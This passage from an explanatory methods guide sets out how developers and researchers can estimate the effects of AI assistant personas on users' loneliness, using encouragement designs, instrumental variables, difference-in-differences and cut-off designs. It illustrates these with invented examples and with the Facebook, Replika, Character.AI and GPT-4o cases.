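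The analysis covers 944 people. Among those who had asked for an AI, satisfaction was 1.22 points higher with the AI than with the human. Among those who had asked for a human, it was 0.52 points higher with the AI, but they did not feel they received significantly more empathy from it. A persona trial would be designed to detect this kind of difference, where the AI's advantage is larger among people who wanted it. The results also suggest that being refused a preference does not necessarily make a short conversation unsatisfying, since people who wanted a human were still more satisfied with the AI.

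Shi and colleagues also report a benefit of "choice congruence", meaning that people assigned to the AI rated it higher if they had asked for it. This comparison between people who wanted an AI and people who wanted a human is not randomised. An automated analysis found the AI's replies equally empathetic to both groups, so the difference in ratings probably comes from the people, but it could reflect their general attitude to AI rather than the match between request and partner. Separating these explanations would require a group that was free to choose, which these experiments did not have. The experiments also recorded reactions minutes after one conversation and did not measure loneliness or dependence.

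## Encouraging users towards a persona at random

Preference trials assign some users a persona they didn't choose, and those users may resent it or leave. An encouragement design lets all users choose their persona and how much they use it, and randomises only a nudge towards one persona. A developer could make the warm voice the default for a random half of new users or invite a random half of existing users to try it. If the voice is buried in the settings menu, the developer could also move it to the main screen for a random half of users.

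The method works for anything a company can make easier but can't impose. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) gives the example of a Facebook test of whether receiving feedback makes people more active. Researchers can't make a user's friends comment, but they can make commenting slightly harder by collapsing the comment box for a randomly chosen share of those friends.

### Four kinds of user

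Users fall into four types according to how they respond to the nudge. Compliers use the warm persona if nudged and the plain one otherwise. Always-takers use the warm persona and never-takers use the plain one, whether or not they are nudged. Defiers use the warm persona only if they are not nudged. According to the tutorial *Non Compliance and LATE*, the names come from drug trials, in which some patients refuse their medicine and some in the placebo group obtain it. A person's type depends on the particular nudge, since someone who ignores a banner may still accept a new default.

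Suppose 30% of users have the warm persona without an invitation and 50% have it with one. This table describes a new invented population with no defiers.

| Type | Share | Loneliness if not invited | Loneliness if invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 30% | 2.50 (warm) | 2.50 (warm) |
| Compliers | 20% | 2.00 (plain) | 2.05 (warm) |
| Never-takers | 50% | 2.00 (plain) | 2.00 (plain) |
| Everyone | 100% | 2.150 | 2.160 |

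Among people who were not invited, users of the warm persona are 0.50 points lonelier than users of the plain one, and among people who were invited, they are 0.32 points lonelier. Neither gap is the effect of the persona, because users chose which persona to use.

### From the nudge's effect to the persona's

The developer can't tell which of the uninvited plain users are compliers. But random assignment gives the two groups the same mixture of types on average, so

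mean if invited = 0.3 × 2.50 + 0.2 × E[Y(warm) | complier] + 0.5 × 2.00

mean if not invited = 0.3 × 2.50 + 0.2 × E[Y(plain) | complier] + 0.5 × 2.00

Always-takers and never-takers use the same persona in both groups, so their terms cancel when we subtract. What remains is the share of compliers multiplied by the persona's effect on them. That share equals the rise in uptake, which gives

effect on compliers = (difference in mean loneliness) / (difference in uptake) = (2.160 − 2.150) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.05

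Economists call the nudge an instrumental variable and the result a local average treatment effect. The ratio's numerator, an intention-to-treat comparison, is useful by itself because it shows that inviting everyone would raise mean loneliness by 0.010. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a trial that allowed some students to use AI, makes the same point about universities, which can permit AI but can't make students use it.

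### What the ratio assumes

Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved that the ratio gives the effect on compliers under certain conditions. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993; final version 1996), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, examined similar conditions in more detail and worked out what happens when they fail. In a persona trial, the conditions are as follows.

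- The nudge is random.
- It changes how many people use the persona.
- It affects wellbeing only by changing which persona people use (the exclusion restriction).
- There are no defiers (an assumption called monotonicity).

A developer can guarantee the first condition and check the second in its usage logs. The exclusion restriction is harder to defend because randomising the nudge does not ensure it, as Imbens and Angrist point out. One of their examples is the Vietnam-era draft lottery, which gave men random numbers that set their priority for conscription. Comparing men with low and high numbers can show how military service affected the earnings of those who served only because of their number. But if some men with low numbers stayed in college to avoid the draft, the lottery also changed their earnings through their education, and the ratio would wrongly attribute that change to military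 service.

Defiers can hide an effect completely. Suppose 25% of users are compliers, whom the warm persona makes 0.05 points lonelier, and 5% are defiers, whom it makes 0.25 points lonelier. The invitation increases uptake by 20 percentage points. It raises mean loneliness by 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 points by leading compliers to use the persona, and lowers it by 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 points by leading defiers not to. These changes cancel out, so the trial shows no effect even though the persona harms both groups.

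Defiers are more likely when a trial compares two nudges than when it compares one nudge with none. Imbens and Angrist describe two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. The more lenient official accepts more people, but may still reject some whom the other would have accepted. Similarly, "a voice that keeps you company" might attract more users than "a more natural voice" but put off some who would have accepted the second description. Even when a trial compares one invitation with none, a pushy invitation could put off people who would have found the voice themselves.

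Invited users may also tell their friends about the voice. *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (2016) recommends keeping encouragement personal and private, so that one person's invitation doesn't change another's choice.

### Why weak nudges need huge samples

Dividing by 0.20 multiplies the random error in the loneliness comparison by five. Since reducing that error fivefold takes 25 times as many people, the trial needs about 25 times the sample of one in which everyone uses their assigned persona. The variance formula that Imbens and Angrist give leads to the same figure. With equal groups, N people in total and a standard deviation of σ, it simplifies to

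variance of the estimated effect = 4σ² / (N × rise in uptake²)

The table shows the sample needed for 80% power to detect an effect of 0.05 on compliers, using the standard deviation of 0.77 from the MIT and OpenAI trial. The last column shows the error if the nudge itself raises everyone's loneliness by 0.01.

| Rise in uptake | People per group | Error from a direct effect of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
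| 100 points | 3,720 | 0.01 |
| 50 points | 14,900 | 0.02 |
| 20 points | 93,100 | 0.05 |
| 10 points | 372,000 | 0.10 |

Adjusting for starting loneliness would reduce the number of people needed from 93,100 to about 33,500. Large companies have enough users for this, but persuading that many people to complete questionnaires is difficult. It makes sense to pilot several nudges first, measuring only uptake, which the logs already record, and then send questionnaires in a trial of the strongest one. If a nudge hardly changes uptake, the ratio's denominator is close to zero, and the estimate can be almost any size, positive or negative.

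### When the nudge has effects of its own

An error of 0.05 is as large as the effect in the example. If the invitation made everyone who received it 0.01 points lonelier, whichever persona they used, the groups would differ by 0.020 and the estimate would double to 0.10. The invitation might also have caused all of the original 0.010 difference, in which case the warm persona would have no effect on compliers.

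A message such as "Feeling alone? Try a warmer voice" could easily affect people who never switch, by comforting them or reminding them that they are alone. There is some evidence from phone use that an announcement can change people's answers before it changes their behaviour much. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) told some participants that they would be paid to use certain apps less, starting in three weeks. In the meantime, these participants used the apps only about 5 minutes a day less than the comparison group, but reported more addiction. The researchers suggest that these participants had hoped to cut down early and were reporting their failure. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an experiment that gave some of Alibaba's customer service agents an AI assistant, acknowledges that access might similarly affect agents who ignore the assistant's suggestions.

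An invitation can also increase total use. Suppose an email about the new voice brings people back to the app, so every recipient uses the assistant for two more minutes a day, and each extra minute raises loneliness by 0.004 points. That adds 0.008 to the top of the ratio and 0.04 to the estimate. The extra use is a problem only if the email causes it, because if people talk longer because they enjoy the warm voice, that is part of the voice's effect.

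The best protection against the invitation itself skewing the results is to show the comparison group a similar message about something irrelevant, such as a new colour scheme, and to show both messages only to people who have already opened the app. To check whether the invitation alone affects loneliness, a developer can also randomise it among people who have used the warm voice for months. Almost all of them will keep using the voice whether or not they are invited, so any difference in loneliness between the two groups must come mainly from the invitation. But people who already have the voice may find the invitation less irritating than others do.

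Data can sometimes contradict the exclusion restriction and monotonicity, although Imbens and Angrist describe them as untestable. *Sharp Testable Implications of Encouragement Designs* (2024) is one later paper on such tests. One test follows from the four types. If the assumptions hold, the plain persona's users are never-takers and compliers when there is no invitation, and only never-takers when there is one. An invitation therefore can't raise the share of the whole group who are very lonely and use the plain persona. If that share rises from 8% to 9%, and chance is not a plausible explanation, either the invitation is directly making people lonelier or there are defiers. Passing the test doesn't prove the assumptions, because a small direct effect could go unnoticed.

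When the exclusion restriction is doubtful, the developer can report a range. If the invitation's direct effect is between −0.005 and 0.005, the effect on compliers is between (0.010 − 0.005) / 0.20 = 0.025 and (0.010 + 0.005) / 0.20 = 0.075. *Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance* (2024) derives limits on direct effects from the data. It finds that growing up near a college, which economists have used as a nudge to attend one, raised wages by 4% to 27% even for people who would never have attended. These people made up more than 70% of the population, so the usual ratio would have given a misleading estimate of the benefit of college.

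### Who the compliers are

The effect of 0.05 applies to people who use the persona only if invited, and they may be casual users. The trial can't measure the persona's effect on always-takers because they use it in both groups, and they could be the lonely people the developer worries about most.

Although nobody can identify individual compliers, researchers can describe them as a group. Suppose everyone's average loneliness before the trial was 2.15. People who use the warm persona without an invitation are always-takers, and averaged 2.50. People who decline it after an invitation are never-takers, and averaged 2.00. The compliers' average must then have been

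(2.15 − 0.3 × 2.50 − 0.5 × 2.00) / 0.2 = 2.00

So the compliers were no lonelier than the people who refused the warm voice. *A Binary IV Model for Persuasion* (2024) develops a way to describe the compliers whose behaviour the treatment changed, such as people whom a campaign persuaded to vote. The method assumes that the treatment never has the opposite effect on anyone, so a developer could use it to describe the compliers whom a persona made lonely only if the persona made nobody less lonely. That may not hold for a warm voice, which might comfort some people while isolating others.

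Extending the result to everyone requires strong assumptions. *Partial Identification of the Average Treatment Effect Using Instrumental Variables* (Swanson, Hernán and colleagues, 2018) reviews methods for putting limits on the average effect. In the example, we don't know how lonely always-takers would be with the plain persona or never-takers with the warm one. If both scores could be anywhere from 1 to 4, the average effect could be anywhere from −0.94 to 1.46. Even if we assume that the persona changes nobody's score by more than 0.30, the average effect could be anywhere from −0.23 to 0.25.

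For some decisions, though, compliers are the right people to study. If a developer is deciding whether to make the warm voice the default, a trial that randomises the default estimates the voice's effect on the users who would get it because of that decision. In a reply to commentators, Imbens writes that the men who served because of the draft lottery are arguably the most interesting group for a study of military service, since they were on the margin of serving. He adds that the complier effect was meant to clarify what can be learned from the data, not to change the question of interest.

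A developer can measure a feature's effect on the people who choose it by launching the feature to a random part of its user base. Nobody else can use the feature, so there are no always-takers, and the compliers are all the people who would choose it if given access. The calculation is then the same as in a preference trial, and it again gives 0.10 in the first section's invented population. The method fails if people without access get a warm voice from a competitor.

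Once everyone has the feature, the developer can invite a random half of the warm persona's users to try the plain one for a month. The compliers will then be people who chose the warm persona, although the most attached users will probably refuse. A payment might persuade more of them, but receiving money could also improve their mood.

### Switching back and switching partway

Some people will accept the invitation, try the warm voice for a few days and return to the plain one. If half the compliers do this, the invitation raises uptake by 20 points when uptake means ever trying the voice, and by 10 points when it means still using it at the end. Dividing 0.010 by these increases gives estimates of 0.05 and 0.10. The second estimate is right only if a brief trial of the voice has no lasting effect. Otherwise the invitation has changed the loneliness of people the analysis counts as unaffected,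 which violates the exclusion restriction.

Researchers should therefore define uptake before the trial and report more than one measure of it. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) uses three measures of placement. The first is whether a refugee was placed in a particular canton, the second is whether they also lived there for at least half of a three-year follow-up, and the third is the fraction of that period they spent there. A persona trial could report whether people switched, whether they kept the voice for at least half the trial, and the share of their conversations that used it.

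The cut-off for what counts as use can change the estimated effect a good deal. In *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026), being assigned to use AI raised qualifying use by between 49 and 92 percentage points, depending on the cut-off. The same difference in class participation would therefore imply an effect nearly twice as large under one cut-off as under another.

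When researchers measure uptake as an amount, such as minutes of use, the ratio becomes an average effect per unit of use, called an average causal response. *Two stage least squares estimation of average causal effects* is the standard treatment. The average gives most weight to the people whose use the nudge changes most, and it covers only the range over which their use changes. If an invitation raised average use of the warm voice by 2 minutes a day and loneliness by 0.010 points, the ratio would be 0.005 points per minute. Multiplying that by 60 would not reliably predict the effect of an hour a day, because the invitation may only have moved people from no use to a few minutes, and any serious harm might begin only at much heavier use.

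### Paying people to use Facebook and their phones less

The largest experiments of this kind on digital products and wellbeing used payments to encourage participants. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Zhao and colleagues later adapted this design for their trial of giving up AI.

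During the remaining five weeks, about 90% of people in the comparison groups used the platform on a typical day, compared with 15% to 20% of those offered the larger payment. The researchers measured uptake on a scale from 0, for someone who used the platform as much as the average comparison user, to 1, for someone who never used it. The offer raised this measure by 0.871 for Facebook and 0.893 for Instagram. Because these figures are close to 1, dividing by them changes the results very little, so a direct effect of the money would distort the results far less than in a trial where the encouragement barely changed behavior.

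Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Standard non-experimental analyses of the same data gave estimates that were wrong in unpredictable directions. The results apply only to people who would leave for $25 a week, and fewer than 1% of the users who saw an invitation completed the study. Other apps took up about three-quarters of the time freed by leaving Facebook and all of the time freed by leaving Instagram.

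The phone experiment in *Digital Addiction* tested two ways of getting about 2,000 American adults to spend less time on six kinds of app, including Facebook, YouTube and web browsers. One was a payment of $2.50 for each hour they cut. The other was a tool for setting time limits, which they were encouraged but not paid to use. The payment reduced use by 56 minutes a day and the tool by 22. Allcott and colleagues suspect that the tool would have had a smaller effect if the surveys had not guided people through setting their limits. That suggests developers should expect a guided invitation to have a larger effect than a new item in a settings menu.

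Wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations with the payment and 0.04 with the tool, but neither result was significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests. The gains came mainly from better concentration, with no clear change in happiness or depression. *Digital addiction* (2026), a later policy paper based on this research, calls the improvements modest.

Two nudges allow a rough check of the exclusion restriction. Per hour of reduced use, the payment improved wellbeing by about 0.10 standard deviations and the tool by 0.11. We would expect similar effects if both worked by reducing use of the apps. However, people with the tool cut their use by 22 minutes but spent about 12 of those minutes on other apps, while people with the payment showed no detectable shift. Per hour of reduced total phone use, the tool's effect rises to about 0.24, so the two estimates no longer agree.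 They are too imprecise to show whether the restriction holds, but a persona trial could make the same check by randomising a default and an invitation separately.

### Encouragement experiments with AI

As of November 2026, no encouragement experiment appears to have tested a persona feature of an AI assistant. The nearest studies randomise access to AI or instructions to use it, and measure other outcomes. The trials with students and Alibaba's agents measured learning, class participation and customer service. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people bargained in groups of three with access to an AI that advised them, coached them or negotiated for them. Between 28% and 38% of those with access never used it to make a proposal, even though they could earn a bonus by bargaining well.

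These figures are probably too optimistic for planning a persona trial. Giving people access to something new can raise uptake by 60 or 70 percentage points because nobody in the comparison group has it. Inviting people to try a voice that is already in the settings menu would raise uptake far less, since many of those who want a warm voice will have found it.

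## Learning from updates, withdrawals and staggered releases

Companies often change an assistant's persona or people's access to it for reasons unrelated to research, such as a regulator's order or the arrival of a newer model. Such a change can serve as a natural experiment, in which researchers did not assign the change and the affected users did not choose it. It may reach millions of people, including many who would never join a trial. But because nobody randomised who was affected, researchers need another reason to believe that a comparison group shows what would have happened without the change.

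### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose a developer makes its assistant warmer for Android users at the start of March and leaves the iPhone version unchanged until summer. This table uses invented numbers to show mean loneliness in each group.

| | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android (updated in March) | 2.30 | 2.38 | +0.08 |
| iPhone (not yet updated) | 2.10 | 2.13 | +0.03 |
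| Gap | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |

In April, Android users are 0.25 points lonelier than iPhone users, but they were already 0.20 points lonelier before the update. Over the two months, Android users became 0.08 points lonelier, while iPhone users, who got no update, became 0.03 points lonelier. Difference-in-differences subtracts the unaffected group's change from the affected group's, which gives 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05.

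To see what this assumes, let B be a user's February score, and let Y(new) and Y(old) be the April scores the user would have with the new persona and the old one. The calculation is

{E[Y(new) | Android] − E[B | Android]} − {E[Y(old) | iPhone] − E[B | iPhone]}

Adding and subtracting E[Y(old) | Android] turns this into

E[Y(new) − Y(old) | Android] + {E[Y(old) − B | Android] − E[Y(old) − B | iPhone]}

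The term before the braces is the update's effect on Android users. The braces contain the difference between how much the two groups would have changed if everyone had kept the old persona. The parallel trends assumption is that this difference is zero, so the groups may start at different levels but would have changed by the same amount. If Android users include more students, and exams would have raised the group's loneliness by 0.06 even without the update, the true effect is only 0.02.

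Whether the assumption holds also depends on the scale. Suppose 2% of iPhone users and 4% of Android users are very lonely, and both shares would grow by half without an update. Those increases are 1 and 2 percentage points, so the method would show a harm of 1 point that does not exist.

Researchers usually check the assumption with an event-study plot, which shows the gap between the groups over time relative to its size just before the change. Both rows below end at 0.05 in April.

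| Gap relative to February | Nov | Dec | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady before the update | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Already widening | −0.075 | −0.050 | −0.025 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 |

In the upper row, the gap starts to grow in March, as it would if the update caused the growth. In the lower row, the gap grows by 0.025 every month, and the update makes no visible difference. A steady gap before the update is reassuring, but it can't rule out another event in March that affected only Android users. In a small sample, random error can also hide an earlier drift.

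### Facebook's spread across colleges

The best model for this kind of research comes from social media. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted colleges in stages and enforced the order by requiring a college email address. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, worked out when Facebook had reached each of 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page. They combined these dates with more than 430,000 responses to a health survey that colleges had been running since before Facebook existed. Leaving out individual characteristics, their main model is

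poor mental health = college's usual level + level in that survey wave + β × (1 if the college has Facebook, 0 if not)

The college term removes lasting differences between colleges, which matter because Facebook went to more selective colleges first, and students there already had worse mental health. The survey-wave term removes changes that affected students everywhere. The remaining effect, β, was 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.15. Braghieri and colleagues put this at about 22% of the effect of losing a job, or a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%.

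Their event-study plot shows no drift in the semesters before Facebook arrived. When they allowed groups of colleges to follow different straight-line trends, the estimate fell only to 0.077. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time because they enrolled in different years. Students with longer exposure had worse mental health. This comparison is useful additional evidence because it doesn't require different colleges to have parallel trends.

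The survey did not record who had a Facebook account, so the result measures the effect of Facebook's arrival at a college, including any effect on students who never joined but whose friends did.

The effects of AI personas are rarely as easy to study as those of Facebook's early expansion. Facebook opened to whole colleges on known dates, about 85% of students signed up, and a survey had been asking the same mental health questions for years. A new version of a chatbot often reaches everyone at once, and researchers may not have measured users' loneliness beforehand.

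### One group only, or an age limit

When a change reaches everyone, researchers can still use an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened. If mean loneliness had been rising by 0.01 a month and stood at 2.20 in February, the projection for April would be 2.22. An observed mean of 2.27 would suggest that a March update had added 0.05, but anything else that happened in March could also have caused the increase. The evidence is stronger if the company later reverses the update and loneliness returns to its old path, because any other cause would have to start and stop at the same times as the update.

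An age limit allows a cut-off design (also called regression discontinuity), which compares people just below the limit with people just above it. It assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at that age. If some people below the limit still use the companion, researchers divide the jump in the outcome by the jump in use, as in an encouragement design. For example, if 60% of people just over 18 chat with a companion and 20% of those just under 18 still do, a difference of 0.02 in loneliness implies an effect of use of 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05.

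According to Fortune (2025), Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would at first limit under-18s to two hours a day of open-ended chat with its characters, then end those chats for them by 25 November. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms the November date.

Comparing people just under 18 with people just over 18 would reveal little about loneliness that builds up over months, because it could detect only effects that appear within days. In a survey in February 2026, someone who had turned 18 a week earlier would have had one week of access after more than two months without it, and someone turning 18 a week later would have almost the same history. Comparing 16- and 17-year-olds with 18- and 19-year-olds before and after the restriction would be better. Data from earlier years would help check whether leaving school normally makes the older group's loneliness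 change differently.

It is also hard to tell whom the rule affected. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, describes weak enforcement that let users sign up with a false age. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that the company initially judged age by the type of character a user chose. That would be a serious problem for a study that relied on the company's age labels, because restricted and unrestricted users would differ in their taste in personas. A survey that asks for date of birth avoids this problem.

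Finally, teenagers knew about the change in advance, so the baseline has to come before the announcement. A spokesperson told KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban* that the company had publicised the change widely so that users could adjust. Suppose teenagers' loneliness was 2.20 in September, rose to 2.25 in mid-November as they used up their daily hours and prepared to stop, and reached 2.28 in January, while older users' loneliness stayed constant. The estimated effect would be 0.03 with a November baseline and 0.08 with a September one.

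### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide. Companions that had previously flirted back now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

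This has strengths as a natural experiment, because the pressure came from outside and users had no warning. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, and the share that were negative rose by 11 percentage points. Around the same date in 2022 it had fallen by 1 point, so the difference-in-differences is 12 points. A similar comparison with another Replika update, in June 2023, gives 15 points. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of the total) to 63 (0.65%).

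These comparisons make a seasonal swing an unlikely explanation. They are weaker evidence of how distressed Replika's users were, because an update can change who posts. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 users, 100 are distressed both before and after an update. Before the update, 5% of both distressed and other users post once, so distressed users write 5 of 500 posts, or 1%. Afterwards, half of the distressed users and a fifth of the others post once, so distressed users write 50 of 2,030 posts, or 2.5%. Their share of posts more than doubles although nobody's distress has changed. The study also covered only about 0.15% of the 2.5 million active Replika users reported in the paper.

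The content of the posts is more informative than their number. The researchers read 100 posts that software had labelled as sad and found that 60 linked the sadness to changes in the person's Replika and 40 to losing it altogether. The update almost certainly upset many of the people who posted, but this doesn't show how long they stayed upset or how common such reactions were.

Researchers can't attribute the reaction to the loss of erotic role-play alone. Only subscribers had that feature, which would make free users a natural comparison group, but some free users complained that their companions' personalities had changed too. The company may also have adjusted its filters several times. The return of the old companions in March could have provided a second test, but the main analysis ends in February.

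De Freitas and colleagues concede that the Reddit data cannot establish causation, so they also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Users rated how much they would mourn on a 100-point scale. The rating was 51 when the companion turned cold and 8 when it stayed the same. If users could restore the old companion after it turned cold, the rating fell to 39. Random assignment makes this comparison sound, but users were predicting their feelings, and they may be wrong about how a real loss would affect them a month later.

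### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI removed the model when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, then brought it back after users objected. In late September the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

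Each of these changes is difficult to use as evidence. The August removal was abrupt, but Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours. Questionnaires about the past two weeks would barely detect such a short absence. Once the model returned for paying users, access depended partly on who was willing to pay, which reintroduced self-selection. The September switching depended on what people were talking about, so comparing switched conversations with others would compare distressed users with calmer ones.

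The final retirement lasted long enough that it could have affected users, but they had time to prepare. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* also says that the model remained available through the company's interface for software developers, so determined users could keep talking to it through other apps. If they were also the most attached, a study that counted them as having lost the model would understate the effect of losing it.

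OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.1, another older model that some people had deliberately selected, on the same day as GPT-4o. Researchers could compare changes in loneliness between regular users of the two models. This would remove some of the effect of general annoyance at losing a familiar tool, and leave more of the effect specific to losing GPT-4o. Because the two groups chose their models for different reasons, researchers would also need loneliness scores from well before the announcement to check that loneliness had been changing in parallel in both groups.

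The available evidence is mostly testimony. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), users describe losing a friend, and some credit the model with relieving their anxiety or depression. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar expressions of grief in Japanese and English, alongside comments that were only about performance. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. These show the scale and subject of the protest, but people who were indifferent to the change or relieved by it had little reason to use the hashtag. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), no published study had measured the claims behind the protest as of March 2026.

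### Why losing a persona is not the reverse of having it

People's suffering when a persona disappears doesn't show that the persona was good for them. Judging that requires comparing how they fared with how they would have fared if they had never used it, as this invented example shows.

| Mean loneliness | One month after the withdrawal | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the warm persona | 2.00 | 2.00 |
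| Still has it | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Had it and lost it | 2.30 | 2.02 |

Having the persona raises loneliness by 0.10 points (2.10 − 2.00), a small harm. Losing it raises loneliness by 0.20 points (2.30 − 2.10) after one month, because people miss it. A researcher who reversed the sign of that second figure would wrongly conclude that the persona had been reducing loneliness by 0.20 points. By the sixth month, people who lost the persona are 0.08 points less lonely than people who kept it, which a study that ended after one month would not detect.

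Grief after a withdrawal is good evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show whether the persona was harmful, harmless or helpful. The circumstances of the loss also matter. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, loneliness fell when people gave up AI for two weeks, but unlike Replika's users, they had volunteered, were paid and expected to get their assistants back.

For some decisions, though, a developer needs to know the effect of losing a persona. A company considering a withdrawal has to plan for the first month after it as well as the sixth. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who over-relied on companion chatbots, one minor described managing their mental health with an app they could no longer use because of an age restriction. Users in that study asked for time to adjust and for alternatives, though many still supported stronger protection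 for minors.

### When users choose the date themselves

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, whose interviews appeared in the first section, also followed Reddit users for a year before and after they started using an AI companion. It identified 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and dated each person's start from their first post or comment in a Replika forum. The three comparison groups were people who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted in forums about films or cute animals.

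The researchers then matched people by propensity score, which is the estimated probability that someone with given characteristics belongs to the companion group. They estimated it from how often people posted, the words they used, and how often they expressed loneliness, depression and similar states. They sorted everyone into 100 bands by this score and compared people within each band, dropping bands with too few members. This left 1,984 companion users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

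Software then estimated the share of each person's posts that expressed various kinds of distress. The table shows how many percentage points more that share rose among companion users than in each comparison group.

| Posts expressing | Against chatbot users | Against voice-assistant users | Against other Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
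| Suicidal ideation | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

All nine differences are statistically significant. Companion users also came to write more about other people, which *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* counts as a possible benefit.

Users in the study chose whether and when to start using a companion, so this is not a natural experiment in the sense used here, although the design is described as quasi-experimental. Matching and difference-in-differences can remove lasting differences between people, but not the effect of a crisis that leads someone to start. Suppose a quarter of companion users have a break-up one month before their first post, and the break-up raises the share of their posts expressing loneliness by 6 percentage points for six months. The average across all companion users would rise by 0.125 points in the year before the first post and by 0.625 points in the year after.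 The difference of 0.50 points is about what the study found for loneliness, and it would appear even if the companion had no effect.

A crisis that ended soon after the first post would create the opposite error and make the companion look helpful. Economists call this pattern Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who noticed that people's earnings tended to fall just before they joined training programmes. A month-by-month plot can reveal the dip. The Reddit study checked for parallel trends by inspecting smoothed curves, which could easily hide a bad month.

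Matching can itself introduce bias through regression to the mean. Suppose companion users typically express loneliness in 3% of their posts and other people in 1%, and half of the variation among the others in a given year is temporary. Someone from the comparison group who matches at 3% has probably had an unusually lonely year and will tend to fall back to 2%. The companion user stays at 3%, so the companion appears to have added one percentage point. The study's results are consistent with this kind of bias, since its loneliness measure hardly rose among companion users but fell in all three comparison groups.

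The starting date is also a problem, because a person's first post in a Replika forum may come long after their first conversation with the app. The study drew its users from posts written since January 2023, a period that includes the removal of erotic role-play. Some people may have first posted because they had just lost their companion, and their grief would then appear in the results as an effect of having a companion.

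The researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish causality or rule out events in people's lives as an explanation. Their results are a good reason to run trials with lonely users, but weak evidence that companions cause loneliness. They also argue that randomising companion use would be impractical and unethical, but the 21-day Replika trial described earlier did so with consenting adults.

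### What app reviews can show

Reviews are a quicker way to spot an update that users dislike. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, linked 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI to the app version available at the time. They labelled a version a "shock" if its average rating differed from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars. Ratings rose and fell repeatedly, and the falls were often larger than the rises.

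The complaints covered content filters, failed logins, advertisements, poor memory and worse conversations. Words expressing anger or sadness were only slightly more common in negative reviews of shock versions than in those of other versions. Some reviewers wrote about loneliness or addiction, but a fall in ratings after a login failure is not evidence about the persona.

Chance can also produce a shock when versions have few reviews. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6 stars and two versions have 50 reviews each, their averages will differ by more than 0.3 about a third of the time by chance alone. Different people review each version, so a fall in the average doesn't mean that anyone became less satisfied. A company can also change the model on its servers without releasing a new version of the app, so comparing versions would miss the change in persona. Munira and Manikonda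 say that they did not track individuals and could not separate the effects of updates from other influences. A developer can sensibly use reviews to decide which updates to investigate, then measure wellbeing in some other way.

### Staging a release so that it can be studied

A developer that plans to release a voice feature region by region can get better evidence than any of these events provide. But a region that already has the voice is a poor comparison for one just getting it. Suppose the voice raises loneliness by 0.05 in its first month and by 0.10 from the second month on. One region gets it in March and another in April. Between March and April, loneliness rises by 0.05 in both, so comparing them suggests that the voice has no effect.

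Standard regressions for staggered releases can compare regions that have just received the voice with regions that already had it, without the analyst noticing. Braghieri and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with four newer methods that exclude such comparisons, and found effects that grew over time where the standard regression showed a flat line. The newer methods compare each region only with regions still waiting for the voice, so they can't measure effects after the last region gets it. A developer who wants to measure effects after six months has to keep some regions waiting that long.

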